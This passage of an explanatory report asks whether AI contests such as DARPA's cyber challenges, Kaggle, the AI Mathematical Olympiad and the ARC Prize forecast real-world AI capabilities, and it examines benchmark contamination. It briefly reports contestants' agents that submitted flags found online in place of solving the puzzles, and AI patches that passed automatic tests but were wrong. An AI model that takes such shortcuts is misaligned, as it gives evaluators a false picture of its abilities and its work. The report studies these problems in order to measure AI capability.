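| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Hypothetical machine that did nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish, the actual third-place winner | 254,452 |
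| Theoretical maximum | 568,800 |

Mayhem won even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. The estimate for the idle machine may be somewhat high, since some attacks may have failed only because every real opponent had already repaired the flaw. Those attacks would have succeeded against a machine that repaired nothing. Even so, after three years of work, only two of the seven machines clearly did better than an idle machine would have.

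The next day, Mayhem entered the DEF CON hacking contest against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, DARPA's programme manager, said beforehand that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem did finish last, with 72,047 points, according to LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest. The team just above it scored 73,368, and the winners scored 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

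Mayhem's builders blamed its loss at DEF CON on technical problems and the type of puzzle. On ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, one of them recalled that DARPA's final had around 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen in a harder contest. Brumley also mentored the winning human team. His players once suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem built the attack in a fraction of a second, which required tracking a very complicated program state. But it could look only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to find, while people could invent new ones.

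In *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), DARPA presented the contest as a proof of principle, and Walker compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which "didn't go very far". The comparison was fair, because the contest's programs ran on a simplified operating system made for it, so the competing machines needed much more work before they could handle ordinary software.

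The Pentagon first bought Mayhem's technology more than a year later, under a seven-figure contract covering Navy ships and aircraft, according to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner*. In May 2020 ForAllSecure (2020) announced a contract worth up to $45 million and said that several branches of the US military were using Mayhem. The lead time was therefore a little over a year to the first purchase and three years and nine months to the announcement of wider military use.

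However, the company was selling a narrower product than the one that won. In 2020 it described Mayhem as a "fuzzing solution". Fuzzing, already a standard way to find flaws, means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. DARPA had promised machines that would also repair software by themselves, and it returned to that goal in 2023, after a seven-year gap.

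### The AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of the second hacking challenge planted flaws in real programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team, contrasts this contest's emphasis on practical use with the "contrived computer architecture" of the 2016 contest. It also notes that finalists had to publish their systems as open source.

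| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at the announcement, 25 in a later study |

Most of these figures come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a set of slides by Carney, the programme manager. According to the slides, the final had 70 planted flaws and the systems found 77% of them. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the rate to 86% although the systems had found no more flaws.

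Better AI was only one reason for the improvement over the semifinal. The finalists also had a year to prepare, prize money from the semifinal to fund the work, and three unscored rehearsals. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, but in the final it could earn them even if another team supplied the proof.

These systems found flaws that the organizers had not planted, which is the best evidence that they could do useful work. They found one in the semifinal, in the widely used database software SQLite, and every team found at least one in the final.

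DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per task, but this is probably not the full cost of a repair. Carney's slides define a successful task as a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, and put total spending at $359,000. At $152 each, that would mean about 2,360 successes, but the later study of the final counted only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. Dividing the spending by 590 gives about $610. DARPA may have counted duplicates or left out some of the computing cost. A more useful figure comes from Trail of Bits, which spent $39,600 and produced 19 correct patches, or about $2,100 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. That is still far less than the largest rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

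### Why reliability decided the scores

The later study, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), examines all seven finalists' code and the organisers' records. (This is a different group from the Zhang team that tested models on olympiad problems.) Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, directed the study, and some of the organisers are co-authors. *SoK* mainly found that most of the gap in scores came from whether a system kept running, which does not especially favour the winners' AI.

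The final lasted about 143 hours. Team Atlanta was active throughout and scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than second-placed Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori scored well at first and then almost stopped, probably because one version of Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse, which came last, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before its system failed because the computer that assigned the work ran out of memory.

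Other teams lost points through smaller faults. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-best score for proving flaws, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, and the penalty for wrong answers dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

To measure how hard the problems themselves were, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary techniques on each planted flaw in a laboratory, where other failures could not affect the results. Plain fuzzing, with no AI, found 34 of the 63 flaws. To test repairs, they gave two AI agents an input that triggered each flaw. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patched 33 correctly, and a minimal agent from the winning team patched 31. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied these techniques reliably under contest conditions would have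 finished in the top three.

Reasoning did matter for the other 22 planted flaws the finalists found, which fuzzing had missed. The study attributes these finds largely to language models. For example, one flaw appeared only when the program opened a valid spreadsheet. Random changes to a file almost never produce one, but a language model can read the program's code, work out the format and write a suitable file. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the systems could see a recent change to the code and use it to work out roughly where to look.

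The models still failed on some flaws that required long chains of reasoning, including flaws behind several steps of encryption. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched, including four infinite loops.

Wrong patches were a more serious problem, because many of them passed every automatic test. Human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's apparently successful patches and 46% of the minimal agent's. They still rejected 16% to 21% among the more accurate finalists. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the edges of pictures in the wrong colours. A company that installed such patches without review would sometimes have replaced a known flaw with one it didn't know about.

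For a forecaster, the 54 flaws that at least one team found are therefore a better measure of what AI systems could do in August 2025 than the ranking or any single score. The organisers' records often don't show whether a team missed a flaw because its AI could not find it or because its software had crashed. But the 54 include many flaws that fuzzing alone could have found.

The study also explains why the winning systems did not spread quickly. They ran on rented computer clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source developers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Projects would also have to pay for access to language models, connect the systems to their own software and decide who checks the patches. The study recommends a separate contest track with limited resources and describes early work on OSS-CRS, a common platform that would make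 the finalists' tools easier to use.

### Why the lead times differ

| Contest result | Deployment event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles finish the desert race, October 2005 | Public driverless taxis in Phoenix, October 2020 | 15 years |
| Vehicles finish the street race, November 2007 | The same | Almost 13 years |
| Mayhem wins, August 2016 | First Pentagon contract | Over 1 year |
| Mayhem wins, August 2016 | Use across several military branches, May 2020 | 3 years 9 months |
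| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | Four finalists release their systems, the same day | Zero |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | Software makers issue record numbers of patches, by summer 2026 | About 10 to 12 months |

The lead time depended mainly on how much work remained after the contest. Driverless vehicles needed better sensors, fleets of cars and legal permission. A failure could kill someone, so companies and regulators could not learn by releasing a poor version and fixing it later. Mayhem needed no fleet or operating licence, but its builders had to adapt it from the contest's artificial programs to real ones and teach customers to use it.

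The AI Cyber Challenge used real software from the start, so its systems needed much less adaptation. They still needed a lot of integration, and the lead time might well have been several years if it had depended on projects installing them. General-purpose models shortened the lead time, because a developer who already uses an AI coding agent can ask it to look for flaws, and the agent improves whenever its maker releases a better model.

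The average of these lead times therefore can't serve as a rule for the next DARPA contest. A robotics contest would probably resemble the vehicle races, because someone has to manufacture the robots. A contest with an entirely digital task may give less than a year's notice if general-purpose models are close to doing that task.

### Did the contest foretell the flaw-finding of 2026?

The AI Cyber Challenge was a hit by the definitions used here. It came before the 2026 surge in recorded software flaws, and its finalists had already found flaws that nobody had planted. A software company that took these findings seriously in August 2025 had most of a year to hire people to review patches, or to search its own code before others did.

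The contest also changed some experts' minds. Kim told Georgia Tech (2025) that the winning team had begun "as AI skeptics" and now believed in language models for this kind of work. The team members were skilled hackers with two years of direct experience, so their change of view was useful evidence, and it was public that month.

But the contest was a poor guide to which systems would later do this work. The finalists built complex systems around public models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Team Atlanta concluded that "AI alone isn’t enough" and that traditional program analysis remained essential. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier ones would be good enough if its engineers divided the problem well. Anyone who learned from the winners in 2025 would have expected specialised systems to lead for some time.

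Six months later, the evidence pointed the other way, at least for patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of ordinary coding agents and newer models on the same 63 planted flaws, with default settings and no special instructions. The best combinations patched about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier laboratory test. The seven finalists together had patched 43. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software.

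The comparison favours the newer agents because the testers gave them an input that triggered each flaw, while contestants had to find those inputs themselves. For the same reason, it doesn't show how well the agents would search for flaws. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that appeared successful were wrong. Still, an agent that anyone could install could now do much of what the finalists had spent two years building systems to do.

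Zhang and colleagues accept that the field has advanced and describe the rise in ability in early 2026 as a jump, citing Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed outside the contest. They argue that the finalists' methods remain useful because language models still invent things and give different answers on different runs, and fuzzers and other conventional tools can check their output. That is plausible, and stronger models may also allow much simpler systems.

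The contest probably did little to cause the surge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied technical help and model credits, so their staff may have learned something from it, but the companies were already improving their models for coding. Without DARPA's races, Google would have had far fewer experienced people to hire for its car project in 2009, and driverless taxis might well have arrived later. The Cyber Grand Challenge had less effect than the races but more than the later cyber contest. Brumley and others had worked on automated flaw-finding for over a decade before it, but the prize helped turn their research into a company. The challenge also trained people who competed again. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish, finished third in 2016 and fifth in 2025.

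The AI Cyber Challenge was a fairer test of early warning than the races were, because the surge did not depend on the contest. Its result showed what public models could already do with enough engineering around them. Within months, better models made much of that engineering unnecessary, and nobody could have predicted that from the scores.

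## Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests run all year, on almost any task for which someone has data and a scoring formula. Forecasters can use them in two ways. In most contests, they can track how well AI agents build and test machine-learning models, which agents can now do in place of a human team. In a few, the problems are themselves a test of AI, and forecasters can track how well the systems people enter solve them.

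### Leaderboards, medals and computing limits

Kaggle bases the final ranking on the private part of the test data because a team that submits often enough starts to fit its model to the scores on the public part. The winning team in the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest on visual puzzles, scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard, the figure IntuitionLabs lists, and 24.03% on the private one. With only 120 puzzles in each part, chance alone could produce that difference.

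Medals depend on rank, and the standard varies with the number of teams, as *KompeteAI* (2025) sets out:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

A bronze medal can mean beating 60% of the teams in a small contest or 90% in a large one. In a contest with 6,000 teams, 22 win gold.

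Some contests also limit the computing that entries can use. In these contests, Kaggle runs the entrants' code offline, so the code cannot call a commercial model such as Claude or GPT-6. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry in the 2025 ARC Prize had to solve 240 unseen puzzles on four L4 graphics processors, a modest type of data-centre chip.

### Agents in place of human teams

*MLE-bench*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, reran 75 closed Kaggle contests with AI agents as the competitors. An agent receives a contest's description and data, builds a model and submits predictions. It gets whatever medal its score would have earned on the original human leaderboard. The best of the first agents tested, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, earned at least bronze in 16.9% of the contests.

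The comparison with humans is approximate. Kaggle seldom publishes its hidden answers, so for most contests the researchers had to make a new test set from the published training data. *KompeteAI* describes a second benchmark of 26 contests. Some of them still accept submissions, so Kaggle itself can score the agent on those.

Scores on MLE-bench more than doubled in a year. In October 2025, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of the 75 contests, and gold in 22.67%. In June 2026, *EurekAgent* (2026) reported medals in six of seven contests (85.71%), which its developers had picked from MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 low-complexity contests. An earlier agent called Neo won medals in 48% of the low-complexity contests and 24% of the high-complexity ones, according to *CoMind* (2025), so the FM Agent and EurekAgent scores can't show how much agents improved between October and June.

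These old contests may also appear in the agents' training data, so live contests are a useful check. The CoMind agent competed in eight contests that were still running, with up to 24 hours for each. Like any contestant, it could read the discussions and code that human teams had shared. On average it ranked above about 93% of the human entrants, and it reached the top 5% in three of the eight contests.

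CoMind won medals in 36% of contests on MLE-bench, which reruns past Kaggle contests. A top-5% finish in a large contest earns silver, so the agent's live results were at least roughly as good as its rerun results. There is little sign that remembered solutions inflated the rerun score. However, eight live contests is a small sample, and the human teams still had time to improve their entries after CoMind submitted.

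By 2026 people were winning contests with AI agents they supervised. NVIDIA describes how one of its staff guided agents to first place in a March 2026 contest to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The agents made it practical to try 850 models, and the winning entry combined 150 of them. Lukyanenko reports in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* that his team finished 93rd of more than 6,000 in a harder three-month contest on underground geology. Agents wrote essentially all of his code, while he decided what to try next.

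These ranks are impressive, but they measure a person working with agents. A skilled competitor can stop an agent that is wasting time, and neither account shows how the agents would have ranked alone.

### Did Kaggle anticipate AI's role in research?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of their research. MLE-bench gave a fair early sign of the change in coding. In October 2024, agents could match a medal-winning team in one out of six of its Kaggle contests, and a year later they could do so in more than two out of five. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected agents to do much of the routine work of training models by the end of 2026.

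The live contests gave much less notice than MLE-bench, in which a laboratory reran past contests. NVIDIA's win came 17 months after MLE-bench, when ordinary coding agents had been on sale for about a year. By then a machine-learning engineer could learn more by trying one at work than by waiting for a Kaggle result. For this ability, the live contests at best showed the jump as it happened.

Neither source provides much evidence about the rest of research, because Kaggle's hosts choose the question, collect the data and fix the measure of success before anyone enters. A researcher has to do all of that and then decide whether a surprising result is real. A human still chose the direction in both of the guided entries.

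*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure discovery through Kaggle. It compares agents' ideas with those in human competitors' public notebooks and counts an idea as new if nobody in that contest had tried it. Such an idea may already be known elsewhere in machine learning, so an agent could score well by applying a standard method that the contestants had overlooked, which is useful but falls well short of a discovery.

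### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 to encourage people to build an openly shared AI model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each Kaggle edition has a hidden set of 50 problems with whole-number answers, so software can mark them. Entrants must use open models and run them within Kaggle's computing limits.

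| Edition | Best official score | What laboratories' models could do at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 29 of 50 | Google's specialised systems reached silver level at the IMO |
| Second, 2025 | 34 of 50 | An unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 solved more than 40 of the 50 public-leaderboard problems |
| Third, 2026 | 46 of 50 | Several models reached gold level or full marks at the IMO |

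Only the second edition allows a nearly direct comparison between the open entries and OpenAI's o3. The organisers arranged for OpenAI to run o3 on the problems behind that edition's public leaderboard, with far more computing than Kaggle allows. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, more than three months before the contest closed, so the open entries were behind. Lack of skill was not the reason, since the winning team came from NVIDIA.

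The IMO comparisons are looser because a proof can fail even when a correct number alone would earn the point. The figure for the third edition is also less certain than the others. It comes from Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page that collects benchmark results. If it is right, the winner missed the next prize threshold by one problem. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the Lean proof language, lists that threshold as 47 of 50, with a prize of about $1.6 million.

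The same post reported that the leading entry had solved 38 problems by December 1, 2025, four more than the previous winner. It said the largest model entrants could fit on Kaggle's machines was about the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had released in August. Much of the improvement over the second edition probably came from better open models, which give every team in the next contest a stronger starting point.

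### The ARC Prize

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so memorised answers should not help. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored zero.

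*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles was 20% in the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, and 33% four years later. During the 2024 contest, which ran from June to November, it rose to 55.5%. An increase of 22 points in five months, after about three points a year, is a capability jump. The team that scored 55.5% declined to publish its code, so the prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

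The cap on computing seemed to matter little that year. A Kaggle entry could use about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles. A second leaderboard let people spend up to $10,000 and use commercial models over the internet, but its best score, 53.6%, was almost the same as Kaggle's. Used directly, the commercial models GPT-4o and o1-preview scored only 5% and 18%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, got 43% with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that fit the examples. Much of the ability was already in a public model, and work during the contest season revealed it.

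On December 20, 2024, less than six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle and 87.5% at about $4,560. A person would have charged about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version on some of the public puzzles, and nobody outside the company knows how much that helped.

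In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and his colleagues expected every leading AI system to adopt program search, or something like it, within 12 to 24 months. They later guessed that o3 worked in a similar way. If so, they were right about the method, but it arrived within weeks.

The organisers introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest on it. The winner scored 24.03% at 20 cents per puzzle, using a small model that NVIDIA researchers had fine-tuned. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released days after the contest closed, scored 17.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 31% at 81 cents per puzzle, and 54% at $31 per puzzle with a harness from the start-up Poetiq.

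*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best score on the open leaderboard was 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle. The next Kaggle contest began later and closed on November 2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%.

The lead times below compare each winner with the first public model known to have roughly matched it without an outside harness. Dates and scores for the 2026 models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the score for the released version of o3 comes from a test ARC Prize ran in April 2025.

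| Contest closed | Puzzle set | Winning score | Public model that matched it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | o3, April 2025 (53%) | 5 months |
| November 3, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (31%) | About 2 weeks |
| November 2, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | GPT-5.6, July 2026 (92.5%) | −4 months |

The contest's winning entries went from leading the public models to trailing them within two years. The comparison is not exact, because the organisers test commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set of puzzles to keep the private set from leaking. That difference can't explain why public models were ahead in 2026, since GPT-6 had also scored 95.0% two months before the contest closed. The contest's lead in the first row depends on leaving out public models run with a harness, which had already matched the 2024 winner during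 the contest.

The 2026 contest also had a division for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. Whether that beat the laboratories' models depends on the harness used to test them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in September in the organisation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize's results list gives GPT-6 99.95%, evidently with settings that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

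OpenAI had drawn attention to those settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, although GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own. Contestants could design their harnesses freely, so OpenAI's higher score is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the contest was again about two months behind.

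### How a cap changes what a contest measures

Under these limits, a Kaggle team has to start from a model that anyone can download or one it trained itself. The model must fit on the chips provided and finish in time. A laboratory can use an unpublished model and spend thousands of dollars on one puzzle. When laboratories find a way to raise scores by spending more, as OpenAI did with o3, they immediately pull ahead of the contestants. The contestants catch up after someone publishes a good enough open model or finds a cheaper method.

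A capped contest is a poor place to look for the first appearance of an ability. The top score on the Kaggle leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in November 2025, and within five weeks the state of the art was 54%. However, someone who watched only the laboratories would have wrongly assumed that such scores would stay expensive.

The cost per puzzle fell very fast. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the Kaggle budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 18 points more than Land had nine months earlier and, if that budget still applied, spent at most about one ninetieth as much per puzzle. The 42 cents is about a twelfth of what the organisers had once paid people per puzzle.

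The 24% score of 2025 gave no sign of this, and even the organisers did not foresee it. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that achieving it cheaply still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Four teams did so within ten months. The new ideas may have come quickly, since Faisal credits the year's results to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each puzzle as they work. The field also grew, from 1,455 teams in 2025 to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026.

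Some entries used very little computing power. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). The third-placed team of 2025 had scored 12.64% on the private puzzles.

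For some purposes, the date when an ability becomes cheap to use matters more than the date when it first exists. A company can monitor the customers of its best model and cut off those who misuse it, but it can't do this with an open model running on someone's own computer. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency described in late 2026 relied partly on cheap open models. A government worried about such attackers would want to know how long an ability takes to get from a laboratory to an ordinary computer.

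The ARC Prize allows a rough estimate of how far contest entries lagged behind laboratory models on one ability. Claude Fable 5 had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by June 9, 2026, and contest entries had done so within Kaggle's limits by November 2. The lag was almost five months, or somewhat longer if another laboratory model reached that score before June. During that time, a forecaster could have used the laboratory result as an early warning of the contest result.

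Contest entries may in turn give early warning of what small general-purpose models will soon do. The 2025 winner scored 24%, and about nine months later, at the end of July 2026, DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model reached 61.4%. Its successor scored 78.1% in October 2026, still behind that year's contest winner. A team that builds a system for one kind of puzzle can cut costs in ways that a general model can't, so its result shows first that the puzzles can be solved at low cost. A general model may reach a similar cost by a different route, and a cheap puzzle-solver may not be able to do anything else.

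Existing hacking contests don't measure what an attacker with a downloaded model and a few graphics cards could do, because they mostly let entrants use any model they can get and spend as much as they like. A division with Kaggle's limits, in which every agent had to run offline on the same fixed set of chips, would measure this roughly. The ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, which would be a bad idea in a hacking contest.

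## Whether scores from different years can be compared

The ARC Prize used its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in both 2025 and 2026, so the rise in the winning score from 24% to 91% is fairly easy to interpret. Most contests write new problems every year, and their rules and contestants change too. An AI system may score higher than its predecessor because it is more able, because the problems were easier, or because it had seen them before. Its rank also depends on which humans competed that year.

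### How contest problems reach a model

Organisers usually publish everything after a contest. The IOI (2025), for instance, posts its tasks, test cases and solutions. Hacking teams also write up how they found each flag. The next model may have trained on all of this. *Test of Time* (2025) lists exact copies, near-duplicates and derived material among the forms of contamination. *MathArena* adds an indirect form. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their scores on an old contest will favour the version that suits those problems, even if the training data contained none of them.

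*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of copying. The researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a few solved examples and one task from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four tasks in order, with the official solutions and even a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way. When the researchers gave no credit for any item a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of four models. Two of the other models lost less than two points. The penalty is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway.

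*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled test of how much memory adds to one small model's scores. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 14,000, which included three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for the first. On the 2025 paper of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 40.0%, against 21.7% for the first, but it did no better on another contest's problems. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. A rise of ten points on old problems could therefore come entirely from memory, though better training can add more than that.

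Models entered in a live competition are unlikely to have trained on its problems, because the problems are still secret. MathArena's reruns get nearly the same protection by testing models soon after each contest and marking any model released after the contest.

Some contests lack this protection. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) describes an AI-only track that used 50 published puzzles, with the correct flags in files alongside them. An agent with internet access may also look for answers during a contest. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF, reports that some contestants' agents found supposed flags for that year's puzzles on websites and submitted them. The flags were fake, but real ones would have earned the agents points without solving the puzzles.

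New problems can also resemble old ones. MathArena relies on organisers to check that their problems are original. Mathematicians do this carefully, but hacking contests mostly reuse known kinds of flaw. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by Include Security, a security firm whose staff play in these contests, describes the easier puzzles as probably small variations on earlier ones. Players from a leading team told the firm that some cipher puzzles remained harder for AI because fewer write-ups of them existed. According to Macaulay and colleagues, a design that defeats AI works for "a cycle or two", until write-ups of it reach the training data.

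A live score on familiar kinds of puzzle still reflects real ability, but whether the familiarity matters much depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 involved only known weaknesses, so familiar puzzles were a fair test of the skills the attackers needed. The same score would be a much weaker sign that AI could discover a new kind of flaw.

### Scores before and after a training cut-off

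Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test for contamination indirectly. One common method is to compare a model's scores on problems from before its training cut-off (the date its training data ends) with its scores on later problems.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared models' scores on proofs for contest problems from before and after each model's training cut-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.01 points more on the earlier problems, an advantage of 14.4%. The difference was 0.44 points for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. All three results suggest contamination, but only 29 problems, a fifth of the collection, were new to all three models. If the 2025 contests were harder than earlier ones, every model would have scored lower on them even without memorising anything.

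Two other studies found no clear advantage on problems published before a model's training cut-off. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models on programming problems and repeatedly dropped the oldest year from the set. A sudden fall in the average would have suggested that a model had memorised problems up to a certain date, but the averages changed only gradually. *PentestEval* (2025) compared models on security flaws made public before and after their cut-offs, and found no consistent difference. Reading about a flaw may help less when a model still has to carry out the attack. The effect of contamination therefore seems to vary a lot between models and tasks, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting a standard number of points.

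A second method is to alter familiar tasks slightly. On 89 software tasks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that small changes lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. Stronger evidence of leakage came from a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no limits for the singers' voices. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking tests checked.

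### Three years of IOI problems

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reruns the informatics olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026, partly to check for contamination. Each model runs in an ordinary coding agent, with a compiler and the sample tests but no internet access. It receives its score only after the attempt ends.

The 2026 IOI took place from August 9 to 16 (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). Vals AI reports that the tested models had finished training before the 2026 problems came out. For some models the gap was short, since ARC Prize was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September.

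Many models scored lower on the 2026 problems than on those from the two earlier years. Contamination could explain this, because the older problems and their solutions had been online for at least a year, but the 2026 problems may also have been harder. Gemini 4 Argon still scored 100% on the 2026 set, and GPT-6 Astra must have too, because it averaged 100% over the three years. These two models can evidently solve IOI problems they haven't seen. Their scores can't show whether memory helped them with the earlier problems, because they couldn't have scored higher on those than on the 2026 set.

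A model whose training ended before the 2024 contest could help separate the two explanations, because all three sets would be new to it. If it also scored lowest on the 2026 set, the problems had probably become harder. If its three scores were about equal, memory would be the better explanation for the newer models' results. The model would need to solve some of the problems for this comparison to work, and few models that old can.

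Contamination can make a warning come too early or too late, depending on which score it inflates. When it inflates a new model's score on old problems, the forecaster may raise a false alarm about an ability the model doesn't have yet. When it inflates last year's score, this year's live result looks like a smaller improvement than it is, and the warning comes late.

Memorized problems can also make the deployment date look too early. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had partly memorized the 2025 IMO problems when it matched the gold-medal results that December, the public gained the ability later than that, and the contest gave more than four to five months' warning. Entering models in the live contest removes most of this distortion, as does rerunning the contest only with models that finished training before it took place.

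### When the problems get harder

A simple model from the theory of exams shows how much difficulty can affect a score:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Here P is the chance of solving a problem, a is the entrant's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. An entrant with a = 1 has a 73% chance at d = 0 but only a 12% chance at d = 3. With no change in ability, it would solve about 29 of 40 problems in a year when all had d = 0 and about five in a year when all had d = 3.

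The score depends only on the difference between the model's ability, a, and the puzzles' difficulty, d, so neither can be worked out from a single result. Someone can separate them by rerunning an old model on the new puzzles. Suppose last year's best model solved 50% of last year's puzzles, and this year's best model solves 50% of this year's. If last year's model solves only 27% of this year's puzzles, then the puzzles have become harder and the best model has improved, even though the top score hasn't changed.

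| | Last year's puzzles | This year's puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 50% | 27% (rerun) |
| This year's model | 73% (calculated) | 50% |

A model solves 50% of puzzles when its ability equals their difficulty, and 27% when their difficulty is one unit higher. This year's puzzles are therefore one unit harder than last year's, and the new model must be one unit better to solve half of them. It would have solved about 73% of last year's puzzles.

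The estimate is rough when a contest is small. With 40 equally hard puzzles and one attempt at each, the 95% range for the change in difficulty runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 units. Four attempts at each puzzle, MathArena's usual practice, would narrow the range to about 0.5 to 1.5. With an olympiad's six problems and one attempt at each, the tester couldn't be confident that the problems had become harder at all.

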